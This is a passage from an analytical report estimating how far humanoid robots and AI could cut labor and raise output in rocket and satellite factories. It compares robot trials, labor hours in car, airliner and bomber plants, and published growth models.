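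AGIBOT reports a success rate of more than 99.9% over 140 hours and says stoppages took up less than 4% of the time. It also reports up to 310 units an hour and 19 to 20 seconds per operation. At that pace, one robot handling one unit at a time could finish only about 185 an hour, so either several robots shared the work or each operation covered more than one unit.

| Robot and task | Time per cycle | Success rate | Time run |
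|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal, 2025 | 84 seconds required, about 150 on average | Target above 99%, result not published | 1,250 hours |
| Xiaomi, loading nuts, March 2026 | 76 seconds | 90.2% | 3 hours |
| Xiaomi, loading nuts, July 2026 | Not published | 98% | Not published |
| Xiaomi, sorting panels, November 2026 | Not published | Not published; 90% in July | 8 hours |
| PIABOT G2, electronics plant | About 13 seconds on average | No errors in 2,283 tasks | 8 hours |
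| AGIBOT, production line | 19–20 seconds | Above 99.9% | 140 hours |

All the success rates come from the companies that make the robots. Every run in the table except Figure 02's amounts to less than a month of single-shift work, so these trials can't show how often a robot would break down over a year.

Robot makers are adding capacity far faster than factories are reporting results. Figure can build 12,000 robots a year, and UBTECH, a Chinese maker, opened a plant in September designed for more than 10,000 (Le Fil Robotique, *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes*, 2026). Hexagon is trying to move its AEON robot from pilots toward deployments of 1,000 (Koetsier, *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, 2026), but BMW's trial of AEON in Leipzig was still a pilot in March. Tesla has installed most of a line for a million Optimus humanoids a year in Fremont. In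 its October update, it called production there an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). These annual figures are rated capacity, not actual output, and the robots that are built aren't necessarily doing useful work in other factories.

Prices are just as hard to determine, since none of these trials came with a published cost per robot. Aitu, a Chinese company whose robots handle fabric in clothing factories, told Xinhua that each robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. That is the seller's estimate for a narrow job in a high-volume industry.

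### Which rocket and satellite jobs look reachable

The table compares the manual work left in rocket and satellite factories with the closest task that robots have done elsewhere. The outlooks are judgments, since there seem to be no published trials of these robots on flight hardware.

| Work | Nearest evidence | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering parts into kits | Figure 03 sorting car parts | Reachable now for light parts |
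| Loading machines and test fixtures | Figure 02 loading sheet metal | Reachable now where volume is high |
| Fasteners that are easy to reach | Xiaomi's nut loading | Close, but needs fewer errors |
| Heat-shield tiles | Figure 02 placing parts within 5 mm | Plausible within a few years |
| Satellite insulation blankets | Aitu separating fabric | Plausible for one material at a time |
| Cables and connectors | Fabric and flexible panels, loosely | Probably later |
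| Pipes in tight spaces | None found | Probably later |
| Finding and repairing faults | None found | Probably last |

Slow robots are less of a problem in a rocket factory than in a car factory. SpaceX finishes a Falcon second stage about every 53 hours, so few of its tasks have to be finished within 76 seconds. A robot that works at half a person's speed for 140 hours a week does as much as a person in 70 hours.

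Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. Five-millimeter accuracy is good enough for placing sheet metal on a fixture that guides it into position, but not for fitting propellant pipes. Soft materials are also difficult to handle. Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, a figure that covers only one type of fabric and one product. When a robot threads a cable through a rocket, its arm may also block its cameras.

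Small error rates also add up over a long job. If a robot has to attach 100 connectors and gets each one right 98% of the time, it has only a 13% chance of getting them all right. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. An error the robot notices adds only the time to try again, but a bent pin inside a connector might not show up until a test or the flight.

Low volume makes those errors harder to eliminate. Xiaomi took four months to go from 90.2% to 98% on one task, which would be about 33,000 attempts at one every 76 seconds, eight hours each weekday. A plant building four RS-25 engines a year will never repeat a task that often, so its robots would have to arrive already able to do most of it, or practice on mock-ups. But a robot fitting Starship's heat-shield tiles could get a lot of practice on only a few ships.

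### Will dexterity catch up?

Xiaomi's progress is a good reason to expect rapid improvement. Its failure rate on the nut task fell almost fivefold in four months, from 9.8% to 2%. Another fivefold reduction would bring it to 0.4%, lower than the rate for the company's human workers. But the remaining failures may be harder to fix, because engineers usually deal with the common causes first.

More training data also seems to help a lot. In September, Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behavior (Salvador 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Robots should do better in factories, which are more predictable than homes, but ones that fail in 44% of household trials are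 still a long way from fitting cables inside a rocket without supervision.

The amount of robot training data could soon grow greatly. Xiaomi trained its latest model on 100,000 hours of robot data. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practice tasks, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). If 10,000 of them practiced for 10 hours a day, they would produce 100,000 hours of data daily. A company can also copy what one robot learns to all the others, but has to train each new technician separately.

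The main argument for slower progress is hardware. Musk told analysts in October that Optimus still needed work on its AI, mechanical design and reliability, including making sure it doesn't wear out after a month. He agreed that the hand was the main problem, because fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant use, and they can't heal like skin. Figure's robots at BMW failed most often at the forearm, and engineers had to redesign the wrist electronics for the next model. Such fixes take longer than software updates because a new hand needs new parts, new tooling and months of wear tests.

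Durability also decides whether a robot is worth buying. A $100,000 robot that runs 20 hours a day costs about $170 an hour if it lasts a month, more than twice the $75 value of a technician's hour in the break-even example. If it lasts three years, it costs less than $5 an hour, so even a slow robot would be cheap.

Hardware will probably hold robots back longer than AI software will, at least for work on cables and pipes. Musk expects to solve Optimus's remaining problems and start delivering robots to other companies around the end of 2027, for jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. In December he said large-scale production could begin around the same time, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Since his dates tend to slip and those first jobs are simpler than rocket assembly, 2028 seems optimistic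 for robots that can do much of a rocket's wiring and plumbing.

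## How little labor do high-volume factories need for complex machines?

Assembling a two-tonne car in an efficient plant takes 15 to 20 hours of labor, or about 0.01 hours per kilogram. A mass-produced satellite takes at least 50 times as much labor per kilogram, but cars are too different from satellites to be a realistic target. Airliners are a closer match, and they suggest that companies could build satellites and rocket stages with perhaps a fifth of today's labor if they built enough of them. This evidence is weak because the headcounts behind it are mostly guesses.

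### Cars

The Harbour Report has compared labor at North American car factories since 1989. It counts all the hourly and salaried labor needed to stamp body panels, make engines and transmissions, and assemble the vehicle (Automotive Industries, *Productivity Gap Among North American Automakers Narrows in Harbour Report 2006*, 2006). In 2005, company averages ranged from 28.5 hours per vehicle at Nissan to 35.8 at Ford (Fox News, 2015). The assembly plant that needed the least labor, Ford's in Atlanta, took 15.37 hours per vehicle (Assembly Magazine), excluding the labor to make engines and transmissions.

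Official labor statistics imply a higher figure, about 60 hours per vehicle in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 604 million hours of work in US motor vehicle manufacturing that year. The News Wheel's *China Produced 2.5 Times More Cars Than the US in 2025* reports that China built over 25 million vehicles, 2.5 times the US total, so the US built about 10 million. The hours include work on heavy trucks and at startups that build few cars, but exclude work at most parts suppliers.

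Xiaomi's car factory in Beijing is one of the most automated in China. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *China speed reshapes global vehicle manufacturing* reports that it makes 1,000 cars a day with two shifts of 1,000 workers, who do the assembly tasks that Xiaomi hasn't automated:

2,000 people × 8 hours ÷ 1,000 cars = 16 hours per car

The assumed eight-hour shift may be too short. Kumar's *China builds a car every 60 seconds* gives Xiaomi's takt time as 76 seconds. At that pace 1,000 cars take 21 hours, so the two shifts would have to be longer, and each car would take 21 hours of labor. Neither this figure nor the one based on eight-hour shifts is better than what Ford's Atlanta plant achieved in 2005. Xiaomi's workers may be covering more steps, but the comparison suggests that 20 years of better robots haven't removed most of the assembly work that remained. Tesla's failed attempt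 at full automation in 2018 supports the same conclusion.

Other Chinese plants run at similar speeds, including a BYD factory that finishes a car every 60 seconds (SlashGear's *This Factory In China Builds A Car Every 60 Seconds*). According to a Financial Times report quoted in InsideEVs' *Audi Went To China To Build Cars. China Rebuilt Audi Instead*, more than 800 robots weld car frames at Audi's plant in Changchun, and robots outnumber people on every shift.

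Production volume seems to matter at least as much as robots. In *Why Automakers Need To Focus On Labor Cost Per Vehicle*, Schmidt, Hirsch and Wong compared more than 250 assembly plants using 2024 data. Labor cost an average of $585 per vehicle at Chinese carmakers and $1,341 at US ones, though much of that gap comes from wages. Companies that make only electric vehicles have broadly similar products, but their labor costs ranged almost ninefold, from $1,502 to $13,291 per vehicle, which the paper attributes to low production volumes.

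The US figure also allows a rough check on the hours. According to Autoblog's *Chrysler ties Toyota for most efficient manufacturer* (2008), a difference of 3.5 hours per vehicle between carmakers was worth about $260 in 2007, or $74 an hour. At that rate, $1,341 would pay for about 18 hours. Labor has probably become more expensive since, so the true number of hours may be lower.

### Single-aisle airliners

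The Boeing 737 is a better comparison for a rocket, because much of the work is the same. As the fuselage moves down the line, mechanics install wiring, hydraulics, plumbing and insulation, according to The Seattle Times' *Speeding 737 production*. They use lasers to help align the wings. They test systems as they build the airplane, then fuel and run the engines.

Boeing has published how long final assembly of the 737 takes, but apparently not how many labor hours it needs. Boeing (2005) said it had cut final assembly by half, to 11 days, partly by putting the airplanes on a line that moves two inches a minute. By 2016 it was down to nine days, and the factory in Renton, Washington, was making 42 airplanes a month (*How Boeing Builds A 737 In Just Nine Days* (2016)). That is about two per working day, or one every eight working hours if the plant runs two shifts. By Little's law, about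 18 airplanes were in final assembly at any time.

At 42 airplanes a month, every 1,000 people working 2,000 hours a year add about 4,000 hours of labor per airplane. If 5,000 to 10,000 people worked on the 737 at Renton, which is a guess, each airplane took 20,000 to 40,000 hours. A 737 of that generation weighs about 41 tonnes empty, so this is 0.5 to 1 hour per kilogram. This excludes the labor to build the engines and the fuselage, which arrived from Kansas in one piece.

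The price of a 737 puts an upper limit on the labor needed to build it, including suppliers' labor. Outside estimates suggest that airlines pay roughly $50 million after discounts. At $150 an hour, that would buy at most 333,000 hours of labor, or 8 hours per kilogram.

Adding capacity is slow even for such a mature product. In 2023, Boeing announced a new 737 line in a building it already had in Everett, Washington. Workers loaded the first fuselage in late June 2026, according to Boeing's *New 737 production line to boost capacity and predictability* (2026).

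### Bombers at Willow Run

During the Second World War, Ford built B-24 bombers at Willow Run, Michigan, using methods from its car plants. In April 1944, its employees finished 453 bombers in 468 working hours, or about one an hour. The plant ran two nine-hour shifts, six days a week (The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*). Other B-24 factories could make one a day at best, according to Assembly Magazine.

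The plant employed 42,000 people at its peak, according to B24 Australia's *The Manufacturing of the B-24 Bomber*. If that many were still there in April 1944, and each worked 26 shifts of nine hours:

42,000 people × 234 hours ÷ 453 bombers = 21,700 hours per bomber

A B-24 weighed about 16.5 tonnes empty, so this is 1.3 hours per kilogram. That is probably too high for the plant itself, since employment may have fallen from its peak by then, but it leaves out suppliers' labor. Some sources put output at 650 bombers a month, which would mean about 15,000 hours each. But Assembly Magazine describes 650 as the plant's capacity, so the plant may not have actually built that many.

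Complete figures for the fall in hours per B-24 are hard to find, but there are some for a wartime American fighter. The first took 157,000 hours, the tenth 59,000, the 100th 26,500 and the 1,000th 7,800. Hours fell twentyfold, or about 26% with each doubling of output, compared with 20% on the classic aircraft curve. The decline wasn't steady, since the 13th airplane, a slightly revised model, took as long as the tenth. Total labor may have fallen less, because such curves usually describe direct labor, as in *Industrial Time Reduction Curves* (1960), a dissertation on how well they forecast hours.

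Gains across the whole industry were smaller. The US government's Aircraft Resources Control Office found that output per employee rose from 1.05 pounds of airframe per working day in July 1941 to 2.70 in July 1944, a factor of 2.6. With a nine-hour day, 2.70 pounds is about seven hours of labor per kilogram. This is much more than at Willow Run, partly because airframe weight excludes engines and other equipment, and probably also because most plants built fewer aircraft of each type.

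### Starlink terminals

The closest example to a satellite is the equipment SpaceX makes for Starlink customers in Bastrop, Texas. A kit contains a flat antenna that steers its beam electronically, as a Starlink satellite's antennas do, along with a router and cables. In early 2025, SpaceX was making 15,000 kits a day and over 70,000 a week there with more than 1,000 workers, according to Dossett (2025), in *Watch how SpaceX makes 15,000 Starlink satellite internet kits a day*:

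1,000 people × 40 hours ÷ 70,000 kits = 0.57 hours per kit

The factory takes in plastic pellets and raw aluminum and ships boxed kits straight to customers, so its workers do more than assemble bought parts.

SpaceX's Bastrop factory had more than 1,500 employees by May 2026 (Cutshall and Sprague 2026, *Bastrop*). If it makes nearly all of the roughly 200,000 terminals that SpaceX produces each week, each kit now takes about 0.3 hours of labor, half as much as in 2025. A SpaceX manager gave county officials a target of over 10 million kits by the end of 2026. If he meant production in 2026 alone, the target averages about 192,000 kits a week, which is consistent with the 200,000 figure. He may instead have meant the total since the factory opened in 2023, which would be weaker evidence of the current rate.

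Some of the 1,500 people may already be working on other things. SpaceX expects to more than double the site's size in 2026 and start making solar cells, ground-station antennas and satellites for its orbital data centers there.

The table compares these products. The masses are approximate: two tonnes for a car and 5 kg for a Starlink kit.

| Product | Whose hours | Takt time | Hours per unit | Hours per kilogram |
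|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicles, 2025 | Everyone in vehicle manufacturing, not parts suppliers | Varies | about 60 | 0.03 |
| Ford Atlanta, 2005 | Assembly plant only | Not published | 15 | 0.008 |
| Xiaomi car, about 2025 | Two shifts of 1,000 workers | 76 seconds | 16–21 | about 0.01 |
| Starlink kit, early 2025 | 1,000 workers at Bastrop | about 6 seconds | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Starlink kit, 2026 | 1,500 workers at Bastrop | about 3 seconds | 0.3 | 0.06 |
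| Boeing 737, 2016 | Guess of 5,000–10,000 people at Renton | about 8 hours | 20,000–40,000 | 0.5–1 |
| B-24, April 1944 | 42,000 people at Willow Run | about 1 hour | about 22,000 | 1.3 |

The Starlink takt times assume that the factory runs around the clock.

### What would change at higher volume

Hand fitting should shrink a lot. Workers fit parts by hand when the parts vary, and better tooling reduces the variation. At Willow Run, Ford replaced soft metal dies with hard steel ones. The steel dies were more precise and lasted longer, and they did not cause the damage to aluminum parts that many people had expected. Ford also replaced some riveted assemblies with single castings. Carmakers now do this on a larger scale, with castings that can each replace more than 100 pressed parts, according to BCG's *Why Incremental Fixes Won't Save Legacy Automakers* (2025).

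Special tooling is expensive, but its cost per unit falls quickly with volume. If a set of dies and fixtures costs $20 million, a company that builds 100 satellites spends $200,000 on tooling for each one. At Starlink's rate of about 3,640 satellites a year, the same tooling used for three years would cost about $1,800 per satellite. SpaceX can therefore already justify a lot of tooling, and higher volume would help it less than it would help a company like MDA.

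Most paperwork per unit should shrink too, because engineers write procedures only once. Each piece of flight hardware also needs its own records, but machines can collect much of that data. Constellations have an advantage over airliners because their satellites are nearly identical. Managers of Boeing's 777 line suspected that customers' choices of options caused "dramatic differences" in the labor each airplane took, according to *Analysis of Customer-Driven and Systemic Variation in the Airplane Assembly Process*.

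Some differences would remain at any volume. A turbopump rotor still has to be almost perfectly balanced, and a satellite still has to work in a vacuum. But tight tolerances don't always require much labor, since machines make very precise car engine parts by the million. Cleanrooms slow down every task people do in them, but they can be used for high-volume production. Chip factories are full of them, and SpaceX's plans for Bastrop include what it calls the largest cleanroom in North America.

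Testing is harder to reduce. A carmaker can check a finished car in minutes, while a satellite may spend days in a vacuum chamber and a rocket engine needs a test stand. Automation can remove most of the labor from a long test, but a company can skip tests only if it trusts its production process enough to test just a sample of the units it builds.

How far manufacturers can cut labor depends on how much harm a failure would do. SpaceX can replace a customer's broken Starlink terminal, but nobody can repair a satellite's processors in orbit, so the company plans to test the processors for its orbital data centers intensively before launch. Losing one satellite out of thousands is tolerable, but losing a Falcon second stage usually means losing everything on board. Still, high stakes alone don't explain the labor that goes into space hardware. An airliner failure can kill hundreds of people,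 yet Boeing builds 737s with much less labor per kilogram than most estimates for satellites.

### How large a saving is plausible

A comparison with cars overstates how far satellite labor could fall. It suggests a hundredth of today's level or less, which isn't believable for anything with a rocket engine or a vacuum test and would require volumes that nobody has ordered. Xiaomi makes 1,000 cars a day, while SpaceX takes 14 weeks to make 1,000 satellites. At Xiaomi's pace, a plant would finish Amazon's entire first constellation in just over three days. A comparison with Starlink terminals suggests that labor for Starlink satellites could fall by a factor of 20 to 100, but a terminal has no propulsion and doesn't have to survive a launch.

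The 737 is a more useful comparison. The middle of its range is about 0.7 hours of labor per kilogram, while for both a Starlink satellite and a Falcon second stage it is around 3, four or five times as much. Prices imply a similar ratio. The most labor they allow across the whole supply chain is 44 hours per kilogram for a OneWeb satellite and 8 for a 737, a factor of 5.5. So factories that already build in series could plausibly cut labor per kilogram by a factor of about five. The saving could be much larger for something like the Shuttle's external tank, which took 16 to 34 hours per kilogram, but only with far more orders than the tank ever had.

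This estimate could easily be wrong. If SpaceX's real headcounts are near the low guesses and Boeing's was near the high one, there is almost no gap. If the reverse is true, the factor is closer to 15. Boeing also bought its fuselages and engines, while SpaceX makes most of its hardware itself, so some of the apparent gap is labor done by Boeing's suppliers. The price comparison avoids that problem, but it includes profit and relies on a cost target that OneWeb may not have met.

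Kilograms are also a poor unit for comparing these products. A kilogram of airliner may be a seat or a floor panel, while much of a satellite is electronics. Famous high-volume factories are a biased sample, because they made products that workers could learn to build quickly and that buyers wanted in huge numbers.

Better evidence may come from Bastrop. SpaceX says it is designing its data-center satellites for "high rate, automated production" and expects to start deploying them as early as 2028. If it publishes output and staffing for the satellite line, outsiders could compare output per worker for satellites and terminals made by the same company at the same site.

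## How much faster could a rocket or satellite factory run with AI and robots?

A factory that keeps its buildings and machines could probably produce between 1.4 and 3 times as much with AI and robots. If it now runs a single shift and does most of its work by hand, it might produce eight times as many engines or 20 times as many satellites, but only with more test stands or vacuum chambers. Larger increases would require new production lines. These estimates are for hypothetical plants, because no company has published enough data to calculate them for a real one. They also assume that parts, orders and launches keep up with production, which is not true of many plants today.

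### Longer hours, faster steps and more lines

The comparison with airliners suggests that the labor in each unit can be cut. Doing so makes a satellite cheaper but doesn't necessarily make the factory faster. A company can raise output by running its equipment for more of the week, finishing each step sooner, or adding production lines and plants.

| Source of extra output | Largest possible gain | New capital |
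|---|---|---|
| Longer hours | 4.2-fold from one 40-hour shift | Robots, unless people work the extra shifts |
| Faster steps | Depends on how much of the time is labor | Robots and software |
| More lines and plants | No fixed limit | Buildings, machine tools, test equipment and robots |

A plant that runs 40 of the week's 168 hours can increase its output by at most a factor of 4.2 by running longer. A plant with two 40-hour shifts can increase it by at most 2.1. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run ran 108 hours a week in 1944, so it could have gained less than a factor of 1.6. Robots and machine tools need maintenance, so 150 hours a week is a more realistic maximum than 168.

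A company could keep a plant open all week without robots by using four crews of people, though it would have to find and train them and pay more for night work. Robots matter most where skilled workers are scarce, as they are at Michoud. If a company could easily hire a second crew and hasn't, it probably lacks parts or customers, and robots wouldn't fix that.

### The speed limit of a fixed plant

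Suppose an engine takes 10 days of working time on its critical path. It spends six of those days waiting for people to do something and the other four on machines that run at a fixed speed. If labor becomes ten times as fast, the six days shrink to 0.6 and the total falls to 4.6 days, so the plant finishes an engine 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast labor would leave the four machine days, so the speedup cannot exceed 2.5 times.

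In general, if labor takes up a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times as fast:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

In computing, the same formula is called Amdahl's law, and it limits how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Labor's share of the time | Labor 2 times as fast | 5 times | 10 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
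| 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |

How much a factory speeds up depends more on labor's share of production time than on how fast the robots are. If labor takes 90% of the time, making it five times as fast speeds up the factory more than infinitely fast labor would in a factory where labor takes 60%.

By Little's law, if a plant keeps the same number of units in progress, a shorter cycle time raises throughput by the same factor. But in a line with separate stations, the slowest station limits throughput. Suppose one station takes three days, 90% of it labor, and the next takes two days, 20% of it labor. If labor becomes ten times as fast, the stations take 0.57 and 1.64 days. The line then finishes a unit every 1.64 days instead of every three, so throughput rises by a factor of 1.8, although the first station is 5.3 times as fast.

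Robots on their own don't yet make labor much faster. Figure's robots at BMW averaged about half the required pace, while the fastest trial result, on a simple hole-tapping job, was 1.4 times a worker's speed. A company can also speed up a step by using more robots. Four robots that each work at half a person's pace would be twice as fast as one person, if all four could reach the work. They could probably not do so inside an engine section, where there may be room for only one, but they could around the outside of a tank.

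AI software could have a larger effect on time spent waiting for decisions, as happened with the flawed SLS tank dome at Michoud. Suppose three of the engine's six labor days are spent this way, and AI makes the decisions ten times as fast while people do the hands-on work as before. The engine then takes 7.3 days instead of 10, a speedup of 1.4 without any robots.

### What a production function adds

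Economists usually approach the same question with a production function, an equation that calculates output from the amounts of labor and capital. It requires labor's share of cost instead of its share of time, as well as the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor can replace capital. At an elasticity of zero, every machine needs a fixed crew, and extra workers add no output. At higher elasticities, extra workers can make up for some of the equipment a company lacks, for instance by finishing parts by hand.

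If today's output, labor and capital all equal 1, and capital stays fixed, a common form of the equation is:

output = ((1 − labor share) + labor share × labor^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and the equation becomes the plant formula, with labor's share of cost in place of its share of time. With a labor share of 0.6, ten times the labor therefore gives 2.2 times the output, as before. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the equation simplifies to the Cobb-Douglas form, where output is labor raised to the power of its share. Ten times the labor then gives 10^0.6, or about 4, times the output.

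| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4.0 | 16 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 41 |

Output has a ceiling, however much labor the plant adds, only if the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is below 1. For a single plant over a few months, a value of 0.5 or lower seems more realistic, because extra workers can't do the job of a vacuum chamber. Over several years the elasticity should be higher, since engineers can redesign the product and the process to use more of whatever is cheap. By then the company can also buy more equipment, so the assumption of fixed capital no longer holds.

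A labor share of 0.6 is high for a rocket or satellite plant, where labor is about a third of the cost. With a share of one-third, ten times the labor gives 2.2 times the output under Cobb-Douglas and only 1.4 times at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. But labor can limit production speed even when it is a small share of the cost. A satellite full of expensive bought parts, for example, may spend most of its time in the factory waiting for technicians.

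### Curing, vacuum tests and firings

Working faster would not shorten some steps. Resin in a carbon-fiber tank has to harden, and a satellite in a vacuum chamber has to heat up, cool down and stay at each temperature long enough to reveal faults. Many of these steps already run overnight unattended, so longer working hours would not speed them up either.

A company can usually get around a fixed-length step, such as a vacuum test, by putting more satellites through it at once. If each satellite spends seven days under vacuum, a plant that finishes 10 a week needs 10 chamber places. With 30 places, it can test 30 a week. The test still adds seven days to each satellite's production time, but it no longer limits the plant's output. The extra chambers should cost much less than a whole new plant.

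Test firings would limit an automated factory less than one might expect. An RS-25 fires for only 500 seconds in its acceptance test, and people's work takes up most of its remaining time on the stand. If that work takes a week per engine, a stand can test about 52 engines a year, and cutting it to a day with robots and software would raise that to about 365.

When a factory tests 30 satellites in parallel instead of 10, a fault that shows up at the end of the week may affect three times as many units. Parallel testing also does little to speed up development, where engineers need the result of one test before they can design the next or, as with Starship's heat shield, have to fly the same hardware repeatedly.

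### An engine plant and a satellite plant

The table combines these effects for two hypothetical plants. Each result is the gain from longer hours multiplied by the gain from faster steps. All cases assume robots let the plant run 150 hours a week. Labor takes a smaller share of the time at the engine plant because engines need more machining.

| Case | Hours a week now | Labor's share of time | Labor speed | Gain from hours | Gain from faster steps | Total |
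|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, low | 120 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Engine, middle | 80 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Engine, high | 40 | 0.6 | 10 | 3.75 | 2.2 | 8 |
| Satellite, low | 120 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Satellite, middle | 80 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Satellite, high | 40 | 0.9 | 10 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 20 |

These totals require enough stands, ovens and chambers to handle the extra units. If the existing ones can handle only twice today's output, then output only doubles in all four middle and high cases. In the high satellite case, a plant with 10 chamber places, all in use today, would need about 200.

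The low cases assume a plant that is already busy for most of the week and gets robots slightly better than the ones in the 2026 trials. The middle cases need robots that can do most assembly work, and either several robots on each unit or much less waiting for decisions. Robots are still far from being able to fit cables and pipes, so the middle cases look more likely in the early 2030s than in 2027. The high cases assume very fast labor and equipment that currently sits idle for three-quarters of the week. Few plants are likely to gain that much, because a manufacturer with a full order book would probably have added a shift already.

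Even the middle cases require capital spending. At the hypothetical satellite plant described earlier, 200 technicians each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 8,000 hours. Tripling output would take 24,000 hours of technicians' work a week. A robot that works at half a person's pace for 150 hours a week does as much as a person would in 75 hours, so replacing the technicians entirely would take 320 robots. At $100,000 each, they would cost $32 million.

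Suppliers would also have to triple their deliveries. A plant that adds robots may gain nothing if its suppliers don't, as the missing laser terminals on Lockheed Martin's satellites showed.

### A million tonnes a year

SpaceX's plans would need far larger increases than any fixed plant can give. On the August call, Musk told analysts that Falcon delivers roughly 2,500 tonnes to orbit a year and the rest of the world about 300, according to SpaceX. Musk hopes that Starship will deliver well over a million tonnes a year and "probably ultimately" 10 million. At the 2025 ratio of employees to tonnes, a million tonnes would take:

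22,000 people ÷ 2,213 tonnes × 1,000,000 tonnes = 9.9 million people

That is about 18 times as many people as worked directly in US aerospace in 2023. Ten million tonnes would take nearly 100 million people. These figures are too high because they include many SpaceX employees who run the internet service or work on AI. But even if we count only the 2,800 to 5,300 people who might have built Falcon rockets and Starlink satellites, a million tonnes would take 1.3 to 2.4 million people. So labor per tonne has to fall sharply either way. To reach a million tonnes with 100,000 employees, SpaceX would have to cut it about a hundredfold from the 2025 ratio.

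Reusable rockets can provide only part of that reduction. In the worked example above, a Falcon flight took 27,700 hours of labor. If a Starship flight took as many, 10,000 flights a year would require about 139,000 workers. Reusing the upper stage should lower that number a lot. But most of the million tonnes would be satellites, and SpaceX would have to build each one new.

| If satellites took as much labor per kilogram as | Hours per kilogram | Workers for a million tonnes |
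|---|---|---|
| Today's Starlink satellites | about 3 | 1.5 million |
| A Boeing 737 | about 0.7 | 350,000 |
| A Starlink customer kit | 0.06 | 30,000 |
| A US road vehicle | 0.03 | 15,000 |

These figures leave out suppliers' workers, including those who would make the chips. Even at the labor content of an airliner, SpaceX would need 16 times its present workforce. The company seems to be aiming for a labor content closer to that of a car. In its prospectus, SpaceX said it expected to be the only company making satellites "at the scale of automotive manufacturing".

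That comparison is reasonable by mass. The United States builds about 10 million vehicles a year, weighing about 20 million tonnes at two tonnes each, so a million tonnes of satellites would be 5% of that. A Starship should carry up to 60 V3 satellites in 100 tonnes, or about 1.7 tonnes each. At that mass, a million tonnes a year is 600,000 satellites, 165 times the Redmond plant's current rate.

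In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that car factories build about 0.1 vehicles a year per square foot. At that density, building 600,000 satellites a year would take six million square feet, roughly the size of Tesla's Texas factory. Testing could take much more space. If each satellite spent five days in a vacuum chamber, more than 8,000 would be in chambers at any time. At this scale, a company would have to test most satellites within hours or test only a sample.

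Robots could do much of the work. Replacing 1.5 million workers would take 800,000 robots that each do 75 hours' worth of human work a week, or fewer if AI software did the office work. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so 800,000 is out of reach for now but may be possible by the early 2030s.

### Published estimates for a whole economy

No published estimate seems to cover rocket or satellite factories specifically. Researchers have instead estimated how fast the whole economy could grow once machines can do all the work. Their estimates are much larger than the plant scenarios because robots can also build more robots and factories, so capital is no longer fixed.

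The most detailed calculation comes from Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and no other new technology. Binder's argument has three steps:

1. An AI that can do every remote job can also control a robot, and suitable machinery already exists. People have done skilled work through remote manipulators since the late 1940s.
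2. The robots would be cheap. One that costs $30,000 and replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks.
3. An economy that can build its own workers can put most of its output into building more factories and robots, instead of consuming about four-fifths of it as the US economy does now.

Binder calculates the resulting growth rate from US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it uses. A method from the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. For example, if machines worth $100 can produce another $100 of machines in a year, after replacing whatever wears out, the stock doubles every year. The real calculation applies the same reasoning to steel, electricity, machine tools and everything else at once.

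Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the result would barely change, because they make up a small part of total output. If the economy reinvested only half of what it produced, it would double every 20 months.

Growth would start more slowly because the economy has few robots today and the machine tools for building them are scarce. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise early on as investors competed for machinery and construction workers. A satellite maker trying to expand then would bid against robot makers for the same equipment.

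Denain and Rivière study the narrower question of how fast companies could build robots if demand suddenly became almost unlimited. They use past emergencies as comparisons. US fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. Artillery shell production in the United States and Europe was flat before the invasion of Ukraine and then grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. If demand for humanoid robots jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. These estimates assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots building robots, so they may be too low for the world Binder describes.

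SpaceX would need to increase its annual tonnage about 450-fold from its 2025 level to reach a million tonnes a year. The table shows how long that would take at different growth rates.

| Rate of growth | Basis | Years to grow 450-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times a year | US fighter planes in wartime | 6 |
| Doubling every year | Binder's fully automated economy | 9 |
| 1.7 times a year | Artillery shells after 2022 | 12 |
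| Doubling every two years | Binder's economy if it stops burning fossil fuels | 18 |

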